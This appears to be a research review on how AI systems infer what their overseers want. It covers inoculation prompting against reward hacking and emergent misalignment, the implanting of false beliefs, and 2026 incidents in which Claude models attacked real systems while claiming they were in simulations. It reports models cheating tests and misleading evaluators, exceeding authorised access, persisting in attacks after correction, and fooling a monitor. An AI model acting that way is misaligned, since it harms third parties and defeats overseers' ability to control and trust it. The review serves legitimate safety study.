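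Milli and Dragan proved with a small numerical example that a model can predict people's behaviour better and still lead to worse conclusions about what they want. Their numbers fit a party of nine guests, where three want tea and six want coffee. One tea drinker and two coffee drinkers ask for "something hot", and the others name their drink. An accurate model predicts that a third of each group will say "something hot". If a robot uses this model but wrongly assumes that tea and coffee are equally popular, it can only guess which drink someone who uses the phrase wants. If it makes the same assumption but also wrongly expects two thirds of coffee drinkers to use the phrase, it concludes that such a guest is twice as likely to want coffee as tea, which is correct at this party.

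The less accurate model did better because its error cancelled out the false belief that the drinks were equally popular. Correcting only one of an agent's false beliefs about people can therefore make it serve them worse.

These models also assume that people already know what they want. Someone who has one bad cup of tea may order coffee from then on, and a robot that treats her orders as a settled preference will never offer her tea again. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan et al., 2019) simulated five types of learner finding out what they liked by trying four options over 50 rounds. A robot that assumed they already knew left four of the five types worse off than if they had no help, while one with the right model of how they were learning improved results for four.

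*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) explains that someone who learns to choose well may not reveal how she ranks the options she rejects. The Boltzmann model allows guarantees about how accurately a machine can infer her values, but it implies that she already estimates the value of every option perfectly.

### When obedience protects

A machine that may be wrong about what a person wants could do what she says. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) studies when a machine has reason to let a person switch it off. This depends on how unsure the machine is about what she wants and how reliably she makes decisions.

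Milli and colleagues compared a robot that always obeys with one that infers its owner's wishes from her orders and then does what it thinks best. If its model of her is accurate, the second robot serves her at least as well as the first, and better if she sometimes gives poor orders. Similarly, a guide dog that refuses to step in front of a car serves its owner better than one that always obeys.

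A robot with a wrong model of its owner may do better if it simply obeys her. In simulations, a robot whose model left out things its owner cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot that considered everything she cared about, along with some irrelevant things, was more obedient and still learned to improve on her orders. Leaving things out does more harm because the robot then acts as though it falsely believed they don't matter. For example, a robot that doesn't consider sleep may bring its owner a strong coffee at midnight because she usually enjoys one.

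Milli and colleagues also proposed a way for a robot to detect such gaps. The robot obeys for a trial period and checks whether any preferences it can represent would explain each order. For example, a robot that assumes people want either as much coffee as possible or as little as possible can't explain an order for a medium cup. If such orders are common, it should distrust its model and keep obeying. In their simulations, a trial period of ten orders helped robots with gaps in their models and did no lasting harm to the others.

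This test would not detect the habit of taking the nearer cup, because a liking for tea explains those choices perfectly. Obeying the owner would solve the problem if she said "coffee", but not if the robot treated her reaching for a cup as an order.

### Overseers who see only part of what happened

An overseer who judges an AI's work may be wrong about what the AI did, whereas the person in the examples so far at least knew what she was choosing. In 2017, developers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using the judgments of people who watched it on video. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball but looked as if it was holding the ball, so people approved and the hand learned the wrong behaviour.

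*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) lists similar cases from 2024. In one, a simulated overseer could not tell whether an AI had reached a diamond or a ghost, and the AI learned to approach the ghost. In another, a language model secretly edited a file, which convinced a simulated evaluator that it had completed a checklist. Language models also misled human evaluators who lacked the time or skill to check the models' answers and programs.

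Lang and Forré propose that the machine should credit feedback to what the overseer believes happened. They treat her feedback as a sum over the features she cares about:

feedback = Σ (how far she believes the feature is present) × (how much she values it).

If a person gives a robot hand 1 point because she believes it grasped a ball, when it only hovered in front of it, a machine that ignores her beliefs learns that hovering is worth 1 point. A machine that has a correct model of her beliefs learns that grasping is worth 1 point, and can then try to grasp the ball.

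Even if a machine correctly models a person's beliefs, it may not be able to tell what she wants. Suppose a cleaning robot's owner sees only the living room and assumes that the kitchen is just as tidy. If she gives 5 points when the living room is tidy, her score covers both rooms, and the robot can't tell whether she values a tidy living room at 4 and a tidy kitchen at 1, or the reverse. It needs feedback from an occasion when she believes that only one of them is tidy. Lang and Forré prove that this uncertainty disappears if her beliefs vary enough across all her possible observations to separate all the combinations of features that can occur.

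In practice, nobody can list everything an overseer believes. Lang and Forré show that a less exact model of those beliefs is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that her real beliefs allow. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models but have not tested this.

The machine may also be wrong about facts that it cannot observe. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) shows that such mistakes add error to the values the machine learns, beyond the usual error from having too few comparisons. Collecting more comparisons reduces the usual error, but the machine also needs more accurate beliefs about the hidden facts.

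An AI that models an overseer's beliefs could use that knowledge to mislead her, but even an honest AI can be wrong about what she believes. Suppose she sees the robot hand stop short of a fragile ball and praises it for stopping. If the AI wrongly thinks she believed the hand had grabbed the ball, it will conclude that she wants the ball grabbed and learn to do that.

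## Whether the stated purpose of training changes how an AI behaves later

When an overseer's scores reward something she doesn't want, she can try to correct the scores, or leave them alone and change what she tells the AI about them.

Suppose developers train two copies of an AI to write the same faulty programs. They tell one copy that a teacher needs the faults for a computer security class, and they tell the other nothing. If the copies later behave differently on unrelated tasks, an AI's model of its principals can affect its later behaviour even when both copies behaved the same way in training.

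Experiments have found that the stated purpose of training can change how an AI behaves later. The AI may have learned something about what its trainers want, or it may only have linked the trained behavior to words from training. For example, if an AI was trained to write faulty programs for a class and understands that purpose, it should write sound programs for everyone else. But if it has only linked faults to the word "class", it may write a faulty program for a school that needs a working class timetable.

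### One training example, step by step

In October 2025, two research groups working separately published the same idea and agreed to call it inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used it on programming answers that cheat. One training example might work like this:

1. The developers start with a problem and a cheating answer. The problem asks for a function that adds up the digits of a number, and shows one test, that 123 should give 6. The answer is a function that returns 6 whatever the number.
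2. They add an instruction to the problem, asking for code that passes this test and fails on other inputs.
3. They train the AI to give the cheating answer to the altered problem. The answer itself stays the same.
4. After training, they give the AI ordinary problems without the instruction and check whether its functions really work.

The instruction can be true. In this exercise the developers are asking for code that only passes the test, so an AI that believes them is right about what they want there. Training on the same answer without the instruction is more likely to mislead the AI, because it suggests that people who make ordinary requests want answers that cheat.

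Wichers and colleagues tried the method on four tasks that each taught a useful skill along with a bad habit:

| Task | AI model | Bad habit in the examples | Instruction during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen 2 7B, Mixtral | Passing only the visible test | Write code that works only on that test |
| Scoring restaurant reviews | Llama 3 8B | Giving high scores to reviews that mention ambiance | Score those reviews higher |
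| Finding greatest common divisors | Gemma 2B | Agreeing with the user | Behave as if the user is right |
| Replying to Reddit posts | Qwen 2 7B | Insulting people | Write a mean reply |

On all four tasks, well-chosen instructions weakened the habit and preserved most of the skill. One Qwen model was trained only on cheating answers, yet with two of the four instructions it solved more problems correctly after training than before. It had probably learned from those answers how to follow instructions and write valid code.

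The meaning of the instruction mattered. According to one version, the AI's code would be judged by whether it passed the test shown. According to a control with almost the same wording, the code would be judged by whether it was in Python 3. Both describe a grader, but only the first explains why anyone would want the cheating answers. The Python control and three other irrelevant instructions protected the AI much less.

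Small changes of wording also mattered. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made Gemma much less likely to agree with wrong answers afterwards, but the same instruction with "Respond" in place of "Behave" was far less effective. Both instructions have the same purpose, so Gemma's understanding of that purpose can't explain the difference.

### Same answers, different habits

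Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The habits it learned from these answers depended on the instruction that came with them. When the training instruction was to speak Spanish, GPT-4.1 afterwards answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals, it answered in Spanish with hardly any capitals.

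Tan and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve the trainers' wishes. If an instruction already makes the AI likely to behave in a certain way, training on an example of that behaviour changes little. In the simplest case, the AI chooses among a few fixed answers, and *p* is the probability that it gives the one in the training example. Each training step raises that answer's score in proportion to 1 − *p*. If the AI cheats once in 100 tries without the instruction and 90 times in 100 with it, the instruction reduces 1 − *p* for an example of cheating from 0.99 to 0.1.

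Wichers and colleagues found some support for this. In four of five cases, instructions that drew out more of the bad habit before training were also better at keeping the model from learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth case, no instruction made the Qwen programming model cheat before training, yet the instructions still protected it, so lack of surprise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

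In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a smaller model to write Spanish whenever its instructions began "You are Bob". In later training, those words prevented a general Spanish habit about as well as an explicit request for Spanish did. A similar attempt to link the name Alice with capital letters worked less well. An instruction's effect therefore depends partly on what the AI already associates with it, but that association need not be about what anyone wants.

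### When misconduct spreads

Some habits that AI models learn in training spread into much worse conduct. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Jan Betley and others trained models to give users insecure code without warning them. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. After this training, GPT-4o gave such "misaligned" answers about 20 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent when the questions resembled programming tasks. Researchers call this spread *emergent misalignment*.

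As a control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on these examples didn't show the wider misconduct. Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational purpose explained the code without any malice on the assistant's part.

This control comes closest to comparing the two copies of an AI, one with the teacher's explanation and one without, because the assistant's half of every example was the same. The researchers had also made up the courses, so a false account of the principals seems to have prevented harm.

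Tan and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It worked for training on insecure code and on cheating, and even for training on unusual tastes in art and music, which had also caused some emergent misalignment. For insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similar control instruction that mentioned only writing code did not. The successful instructions describe the assistant, not what its trainers want. The AI may therefore have learned which character to play in the exercise without learning anything about its principals.

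In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported the same problem in the kind of reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses for its commercial models. According to Dubiński and colleagues, models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in other ways, and inoculation reduced this other misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent. MacDiarmid and colleagues think that an AI learns from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that describing the cheating as acceptable interrupts the association.

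Safety training after the cheating was less reliable. It eliminated the misconduct on tests that resembled ordinary conversations, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests where the AI carried out tasks on its own. Anthropic has since used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview, as Africa and Holmes (2026) note in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*.

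### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Dubiński and colleagues retested the educational control with questions that resembled its training examples. They added a note to each question saying that the user was preparing class materials and had legitimate purposes. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time with the note and almost never without it. In one answer about gender roles, it said that women belong in the kitchen. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3 per cent. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note.

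An AI that understood why a security class needed insecure code would have no reason to give the class sexist answers. GPT-4.1's sexist answers therefore suggest that it had partly tied its misconduct to the mention of a class.

Models trained to write insecure code under the "malicious, evil" instruction also misbehaved when given the prompt "You are a direct, honest assistant". That prompt did not cause misbehavior in the original GPT-4.1 or in models trained on secure code.

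In another case, the training data consisted of 90 questions with answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. After training without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when the question had the same format as the training examples. Dubiński and colleagues also trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave that name at most 1 per cent of the time when the instruction was absent from the prompt, but the rate was close to 100 per cent when it was present. The rate was also substantial under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With a different inoculation instruction, only very similar prompts brought the behaviour back, so the range of prompts that trigger it depends on the instruction used in training.

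The source of the training answers also matters. GPT-4.1 was trained to answer trivia questions wrongly, using either answers it had written itself under the training instruction or answers from another model. When given that instruction again, it gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6 per cent of the time if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6 per cent if it had trained on the other model's. The version trained on its own answers also stayed well behaved under similar and opposite instructions. Training a model on its own answers also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1 but not with Qwen3-32B.

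Adding written reasoning to the training examples, for instance that the user wanted a wrong answer, also reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's misaligned answers under the training instruction from 6.3 to 3.1 per cent. The AI may have learned a purpose from this reasoning. But the researchers switched reasoning off during the tests, so the AI may only have learned to associate misconduct with reasoning.

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) studied why some prompts bring misconduct back and others don't. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on bad medical, financial, legal, security and sports advice, using the "malicious, evil" instruction. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time with no instruction and 48.1 per cent with the training instruction. For a range of other prompts, they recorded the *hidden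 state*, a pattern of numbers inside the network just before it answers, and compared it with the average from the training examples.

Prompts that produced a more similar pattern brought back more misconduct. In the smaller model, the correlation with misconduct was 0.89 for pattern similarity and 0.67 for the similarity of the prompts' text. When the suppressed habit was writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. Text similarity may have been a poor predictor there because an instruction not to use capitals shares many words with an instruction to use them.

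The AI is therefore doing more than matching words. But two prompts might produce similar hidden states because the AI thinks its trainers want the same thing in both cases, or because both prompts lead it to play the same character. The correlations also don't show that the similarity causes the misconduct.

### A token with an invented meaning

English instructions have associations that developers can't fully control, so O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, invented a *token*, a unit of text that a language model reads as a single symbol, to name a "quarantine" mode. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which researchers let AI systems misbehave in this mode to study them, and the systems behave well everywhere else. They then trained the model to give risky advice, with prompts that placed it in quarantine mode.

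When the prompt no longer contained the token, the model gave risky advice in 21 per cent of answers. A copy trained with the same prompts but without the documents did so in 49 per cent. Both copies could have associated the advice with the prompts, so the documents seem to explain the lower rate. The comparison isn't perfect, because the copy without the documents processed the token's name as several ordinary tokens.

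The content of the documents also mattered. Documents about misconduct reduced risky advice by about 32 percentage points on average. Documents in which the mode changed nothing, or made the AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, reduced it by about 9 points. When the AI learned risky advice through reinforcement learning instead of from examples, these harmless documents did not protect it.

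However, prompts that used ordinary words to suggest a special mode brought much of the misconduct back:

| Prompt after training | Risky advice | Misconduct on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| No special mode | 21% | 17% |
| "Sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| "Simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| "Quarantine mode", without the token | 51% | 37% |

Before the training on risky advice, all four prompts had produced almost no misconduct.

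In the reinforcement learning experiments, prompts that negated the training instruction often still brought out misconduct, though the strength of the effect varied widely between runs. English synonyms for the token often brought it out too. The models seem to have linked misconduct to the idea of quarantine, whether or not the prompt placed them there. If they had linked it to the exact token, they wouldn't have responded to synonyms, and if they had understood the rule, they would have behaved well when the prompt placed them outside the mode.

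In a separate series of runs, using six times as many documents raised the rate of risky advice from 26 to 38 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the AI learned the examples of misconduct better than the condition attached to them. Ordinary inoculation with English instructions led to risky advice less often than the invented token did.

### Showing the AI how to behave without the instruction

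Ordinary inoculation attaches the instruction to every example, so the AI never sees how to behave without it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) propose *stratified inoculation prompting* to fix this. They set aside a clean 5 per cent of the examples, which show the useful skill without the bad habit. They repeat these clean examples until the set makes up a quarter of the training, and pair them with varied prompts, including some that forbid the habit. The remaining examples carry the inoculation instruction.

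The experiments covered six combinations of AI model, skill and habit, with habits ranging from flattery to dangerous medical advice. In all six, when prompts didn't ask for the habit, it appeared less often with this method than with ordinary inoculation, and on average the AI kept more of the skill. Repeating the clean examples helped even with the inoculation instruction attached, but varying the prompts helped more.

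Developers have to choose the clean examples carefully. When the clean set included bad examples by mistake, the habit appeared much more often in ordinary use. Mistakenly adding the inoculation instruction to clean examples did little harm.

A user can still bring the habit back by asking for it. Africa and Holmes used the stratified method to train on harmful advice, then typed the training instruction. Where the comparison was informative, 12 to 32 per cent of answers were misaligned. They then replaced the instruction with a new token that users can't type, and taught the AI what the token meant before training it on the harmful advice. After that, typing the English instruction produced misaligned answers at most 8 per cent of the time. For a Qwen model trained on dangerous sports advice, the rate fell from 32 to 0.1 per cent.

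When Africa and Holmes put the token back, the misconduct returned, so their method had only hidden it. The method also failed to prevent harassment or agreement with users' wrong answers.

One control experiment suggests that a label needs very little meaning to have its effect. The researchers gave a new token the same starting values as the word "thing" and did not train it to mean anything about harmful advice. After training with this token as the label, the AI's ordinary answers on sports and finance scored 0.152 for danger on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.129 for a token with a learned meaning and 0.126 for an English instruction.

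Irrelevant instructions had given poor protection in the 2025 experiments, where every training example typically carried the instruction. Africa and Holmes also included clean examples under other prompts. An AI that can compare examples with and without an instruction may learn when to misbehave without understanding the instruction. If every example carries the same instruction, the AI can't make that comparison and may have to rely on what the instruction means.

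### Belief or cue

The best evidence that an account of the principals' purposes can change later behavior comes from the educational control, the instruction about how the grader judges code, and the quarantine documents. The cue explanation better fits the return of misconduct under negated prompts and the success of a token that meant little more than "thing". Both explanations are probably partly right, and how much each explains may depend on the training examples.

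To separate the effect of the cue from the effect of the belief, researchers would have to keep the cue the same and change only the belief, much as the contrastive study of reward-seeking gave two copies of an AI opposite beliefs. They could invent two labels, "amber exercise" and "cobalt exercise", and explain them to two copies in made-up documents. One copy would learn that trainers welcome cheating in both kinds of exercise because they want to study it. The other would learn that trainers want honest work in both but use a faulty grader that rewards cheating. The two sets of documents would mention cheating equally often.

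The researchers would then train both copies on the same cheating answers, always with the label "amber exercise". The explanations predict different results:

| Test after training | If the AI learned what its trainers want | If the AI tied cheating to the label |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary task with no label | The copy that learned cheating was welcome cheats less than the other copy | Both copies cheat equally often |
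| A task with the note "This is not an amber exercise" | The copy that learned cheating was welcome behaves as it does on an ordinary task | Both copies cheat more than on an ordinary task |
| A task with the label "cobalt exercise" | The copy that learned cheating was welcome cheats more than on an ordinary task | Neither copy cheats more than on an ordinary task |

The researchers could also take the copy that learned that cheating was welcome and give it new documents saying that the trainers have finished their study and now want honest work in amber exercises. If the copy cheated because of its beliefs about the trainers, it should stop. If it keeps cheating even though it can correctly state what they now want, the amber label is probably causing the cheating.

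## What happens when overseers give an AI a false picture

In the proposed experiment with amber and cobalt exercises, researchers would teach two copies of an AI invented facts about their trainers. Overseers also give AIs false pictures in ordinary testing, sometimes on purpose, as when they stage a crisis to see how an AI reacts, and sometimes because they are mistaken themselves. The AI's behavior then depends on how firmly it holds the false belief and how much that belief guides its actions.

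### How firmly an implanted belief holds

The simplest way to give an AI a false belief is to state it in the instructions. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this with synthetic document finetuning and a technique that edits individual facts inside the network. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that cakes usually bake at 450 °F, when the real figure is 350 °F.

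They counted a belief as deep if it passed three kinds of test:

- **Generality:** the AI uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what a bakery spends on maintenance.
- **Robustness:** the AI keeps the belief when it examines its own answer or when someone argues against it.
- **Internal representation:** the network represents the claim in much the same way as things it learned as true.

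Models that had only read the claim in their instructions used it widely but often gave it up under pressure. Editing the network directly rarely produced a coherent belief. Training on invented documents usually produced beliefs that passed all three kinds of test. Telling these models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense weakened the beliefs only slightly. The models often defended the claim over four rounds of debate with another AI, using details from the invented documents.

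Claims that contradict basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It is hard to say what such a model believes, since the answer depends on the task.

Given these results, overseers who train a plausible false belief into an AI for a test can't count on removing it afterward by telling the AI the truth.

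Training a new copy for every false belief is expensive. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed between special markers in its instructions. They trained it on documents about thousands of false claims, each document preceded by its claim between the markers. They tested it on claims it had never seen, and counted an answer as a success only if it relied on the claim without mentioning where the claim came from.

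On simple questions, the success rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 claims, each tenfold increase added about 0.1. The belief was weaker when a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed. Models trained on documents about one particular claim held on to it more often.

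The low starting figure partly reflects how the researchers counted. When the original model went along with a false claim, it nearly always said that the claim came from its instructions. Training might have taught it to stop saying so without making it believe the claim. Sutradhar and Roger therefore also looked inside the network for signs of words such as "false" and "wrong", and found few when the trained model used a false claim. This is indirect evidence that the model accepted the claim.

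*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why it is hard to tell whether a false statement in the instructions has changed what an AI believes or the AI is treating it as a cue to play a part. The AI's words could be the same in both cases. The paper compares this kind of problem to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe something, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. One can find out by watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. Similarly, researchers can change the evidence in front of an AI and see whether its actions change.

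### Told it was a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of the incidents in July. At the time, the company thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that this explanation gave too much weight to what the models said they believed. It now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

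The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was simulated. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly judged the evidence to be real after about 1 per cent of its actions.

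Bias may not explain all of that gap. The separate copies lacked the earlier context, including the overseers' statement that there was no internet access, and an AI that trusts its overseers has some reason to read a realistic web page as a good imitation. But trust doesn't explain why the model's answers changed. Shortly after it settled on a harmful plan, it acknowledged in up to 88 per cent of its answers that it might be affecting real systems. That share later fell to about 15 per cent, although the evidence that the systems were real was still there.

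Anthropic then replayed moments from the incident with altered evidence. When there were stronger signs of a real system at one decisive point, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. It still took the harmful step about 45 per cent of the time, as before.

A blunt statement that the system was live on the public internet worked better. When it appeared in the latest output, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity made it more inclined to carry on.

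An unreleased research model took more care, spending a long time checking whether its surroundings were real, but it wrongly decided that they were a sealed copy of the internet. It stopped much later, when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off in only 5.5 per cent of runs, so the original run is not good evidence that it would reliably discover its mistake and stop. It always backed off when the researchers began its reasoning for it with a statement that the company was real.

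In another replay, Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the exercise had broken down. Every time, the model gave up within four turns of losing its assigned target. It could act safely without working out whether the internet was real, because it no longer had to choose between finding a new target and failing.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It was largely right about its target but wrong about what its principals had authorised. It came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one in its exercise, and in its reasoning it described the company's website and users as real. When asked whether it had permission to access the system, it said yes 75 per cent of the time. It most often guessed that the company had an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise.

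Anthropic replayed the incident with different information added:

| What the researchers added | How often the model accessed or attacked the real system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made no difference, because the model already accepted that, but evidence about permission made a large one. In the third row, nearly all the remaining activity was reading pages or data. Correcting the model's belief about its principals therefore restored the intended behaviour, but Opus 4.7 had made little effort to check that belief itself. It questioned its authorisation in only 1.5 per cent of replays, and when researchers asked who exactly had given permission, it always conceded that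 nobody had.

### A real person, and the same result

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had its own incident in July 2026 with Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access for a security exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a stranger, whom it called a "persona". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the institute did not yet know to what extent the model had believed it was in a fictional test.

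Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated that question in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Long tasks overflow an AI's working memory, so the model periodically receives a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and removed language that described real people as simulated. They added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the project's owner was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Some copies of the model continued the task in a safe imitation of the internet, while others answered questions about the situation.

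With about four additions, the model said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

If a false belief about the owner had been the whole cause, correcting it should have reduced the attacks. The model might answer a direct question correctly but act on a different belief while it works. The late o3 checkpoint showed a similar split when it stated its developers' wishes correctly but acted on what it expected the grader to reward. If the model has the same kind of split, the overseers still have the same problem, because giving the AI accurate information does not change the belief it acts on.

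This result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one blunt line stopped Mythos 5. The position of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic's line appeared in the most recent output, whereas the institute's corrections were part of a long summary. Anthropic's own reminders lost much of their effect within three turns. The two incidents also involved different tasks.

The model's bad arguments suggest another explanation. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the owner was real, the model often said no because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use. In 12 per cent of answers it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the owner was simulated.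 If the mistakes were random, some should have supported the conclusion that the owner was real. The researchers suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, and so favoured reasoning that made finishing look acceptable. If so, the drive to finish is partly what causes the false belief, and correcting the belief would not remove the drive.

Other models showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did, but its size depended on what they were asked. Six of the seven models in the comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. When the models were asked just whether the owner was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

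An AI's false belief can also mislead its monitors. Anthropic tested an automated monitor on the record of its own Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning, in which it repeatedly asserted that everything was simulated, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

### Suspecting a test

An AI may suspect that its surroundings are simulated or that someone is testing its conduct, and these suspicions tend to have opposite effects. An AI that thinks the people around it are simulated may decide it can't hurt anyone, while one that thinks its overseers are checking its conduct has a reason to behave well.

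Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 invented security exercises to see how often models would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 1 per cent and the later Claude Opus 5.5 in none. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it acts as intended) in only 2 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude models raised it much more often. The researchers could not tell how much of the drop came from better conduct and how much from recognising the test.

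In Anthropic's simulation of the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after saying that their surroundings were simulated. That was true, so the result does not show what they would do if they believed it mistakenly.

AIs also suspect a simulation when they are doing real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that a model showed this suspicion in 0.76 per cent of the company's internal traffic. Even a low rate can produce many false claims, because real work is far more common than testing. Suppose an AI handles 10,000 tasks, of which 100 are simulated, and says it is in a simulation in half of those 100. It is right 50 times. If it also says so in 0.76 per cent of the 9,900 real tasks, it is wrong about 75 times, and three in five of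 its claims to be in a simulation are false.

For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take misconduct seriously even when the AI has said it is in a simulation. An AI that harms people whenever it thinks they are simulated is safe only if it is very good at telling whether they are.

Testers can try to make their scenarios more convincing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test setup whose records the tested models could not reliably distinguish from records of real use. Imitating the whole internet may be harder. In UK AISI's invented security exercises, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results it received were fabricated.

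### Whether to deceive an AI in a test

Overseers may need to deceive an AI to learn what it does when it believes nobody is testing it, because during a test that belief is false. They can avoid lying outright by building a realistic scenario and saying nothing, but the test still works only if the AI is wrong about its situation. The main alternative is to watch the AI in real use, where any harm it causes is real.

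Some situations would also be too dangerous to create for real, such as giving an AI a chance to sabotage a power station. Sutradhar and Roger argue that implanted beliefs let researchers study conditions they cannot stage, including ones that do not exist yet. Anthropic's incidents add a practical reason, since the company's tests had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real, and they did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 would behave in one.

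An implanted belief may not make a test more accurate. Sutradhar and Roger found that training an AI on documents about a single false claim can damage its ability to tell real things from invented ones, so the tested copy may differ from the one people use in more than the intended belief. Their broader method mostly avoided this damage, but it brought no benefit in safety tests because the small model they studied often already acted as though it believed ordinary invented scenarios. More capable models are more suspicious, so they may have more need of an implanted belief but also be harder to deceive.

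The strongest practical objection concerns real warnings. Suppose an overseer tells an AI, "This is real, and people will be hurt." How much that should change the AI's mind depends on how often overseers say the same thing in tests:

odds that it is real, after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning in a real case ÷ chance of the warning in a test).

If overseers always give the warning in both real cases and tests, it is equally likely in either, so the AI learns nothing from it about whether a case is real. If they always give it in real cases but in only one test in 20, it is 20 times as likely in a real case as in a test. Each test that uses the wording of a real warning makes that wording weaker evidence of a real case, and later models may read about such tests in their training data. Guide dog trainers can stage near misses with cars without this problem because they want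 the dog to respond to the car, not to a trainer's claim that the car is dangerous.

Overseers who lie to an AI can also lose its cooperation. In *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden argues that people may one day want to make deals with AIs whose aims differ from their own, for example by offering an AI something in return for revealing its aims. An AI that expects its overseers to lie has little reason to accept. Finnveden suggests that a company could attach a special marker to some messages and promise never to lie in them, while still using invented scenarios elsewhere.

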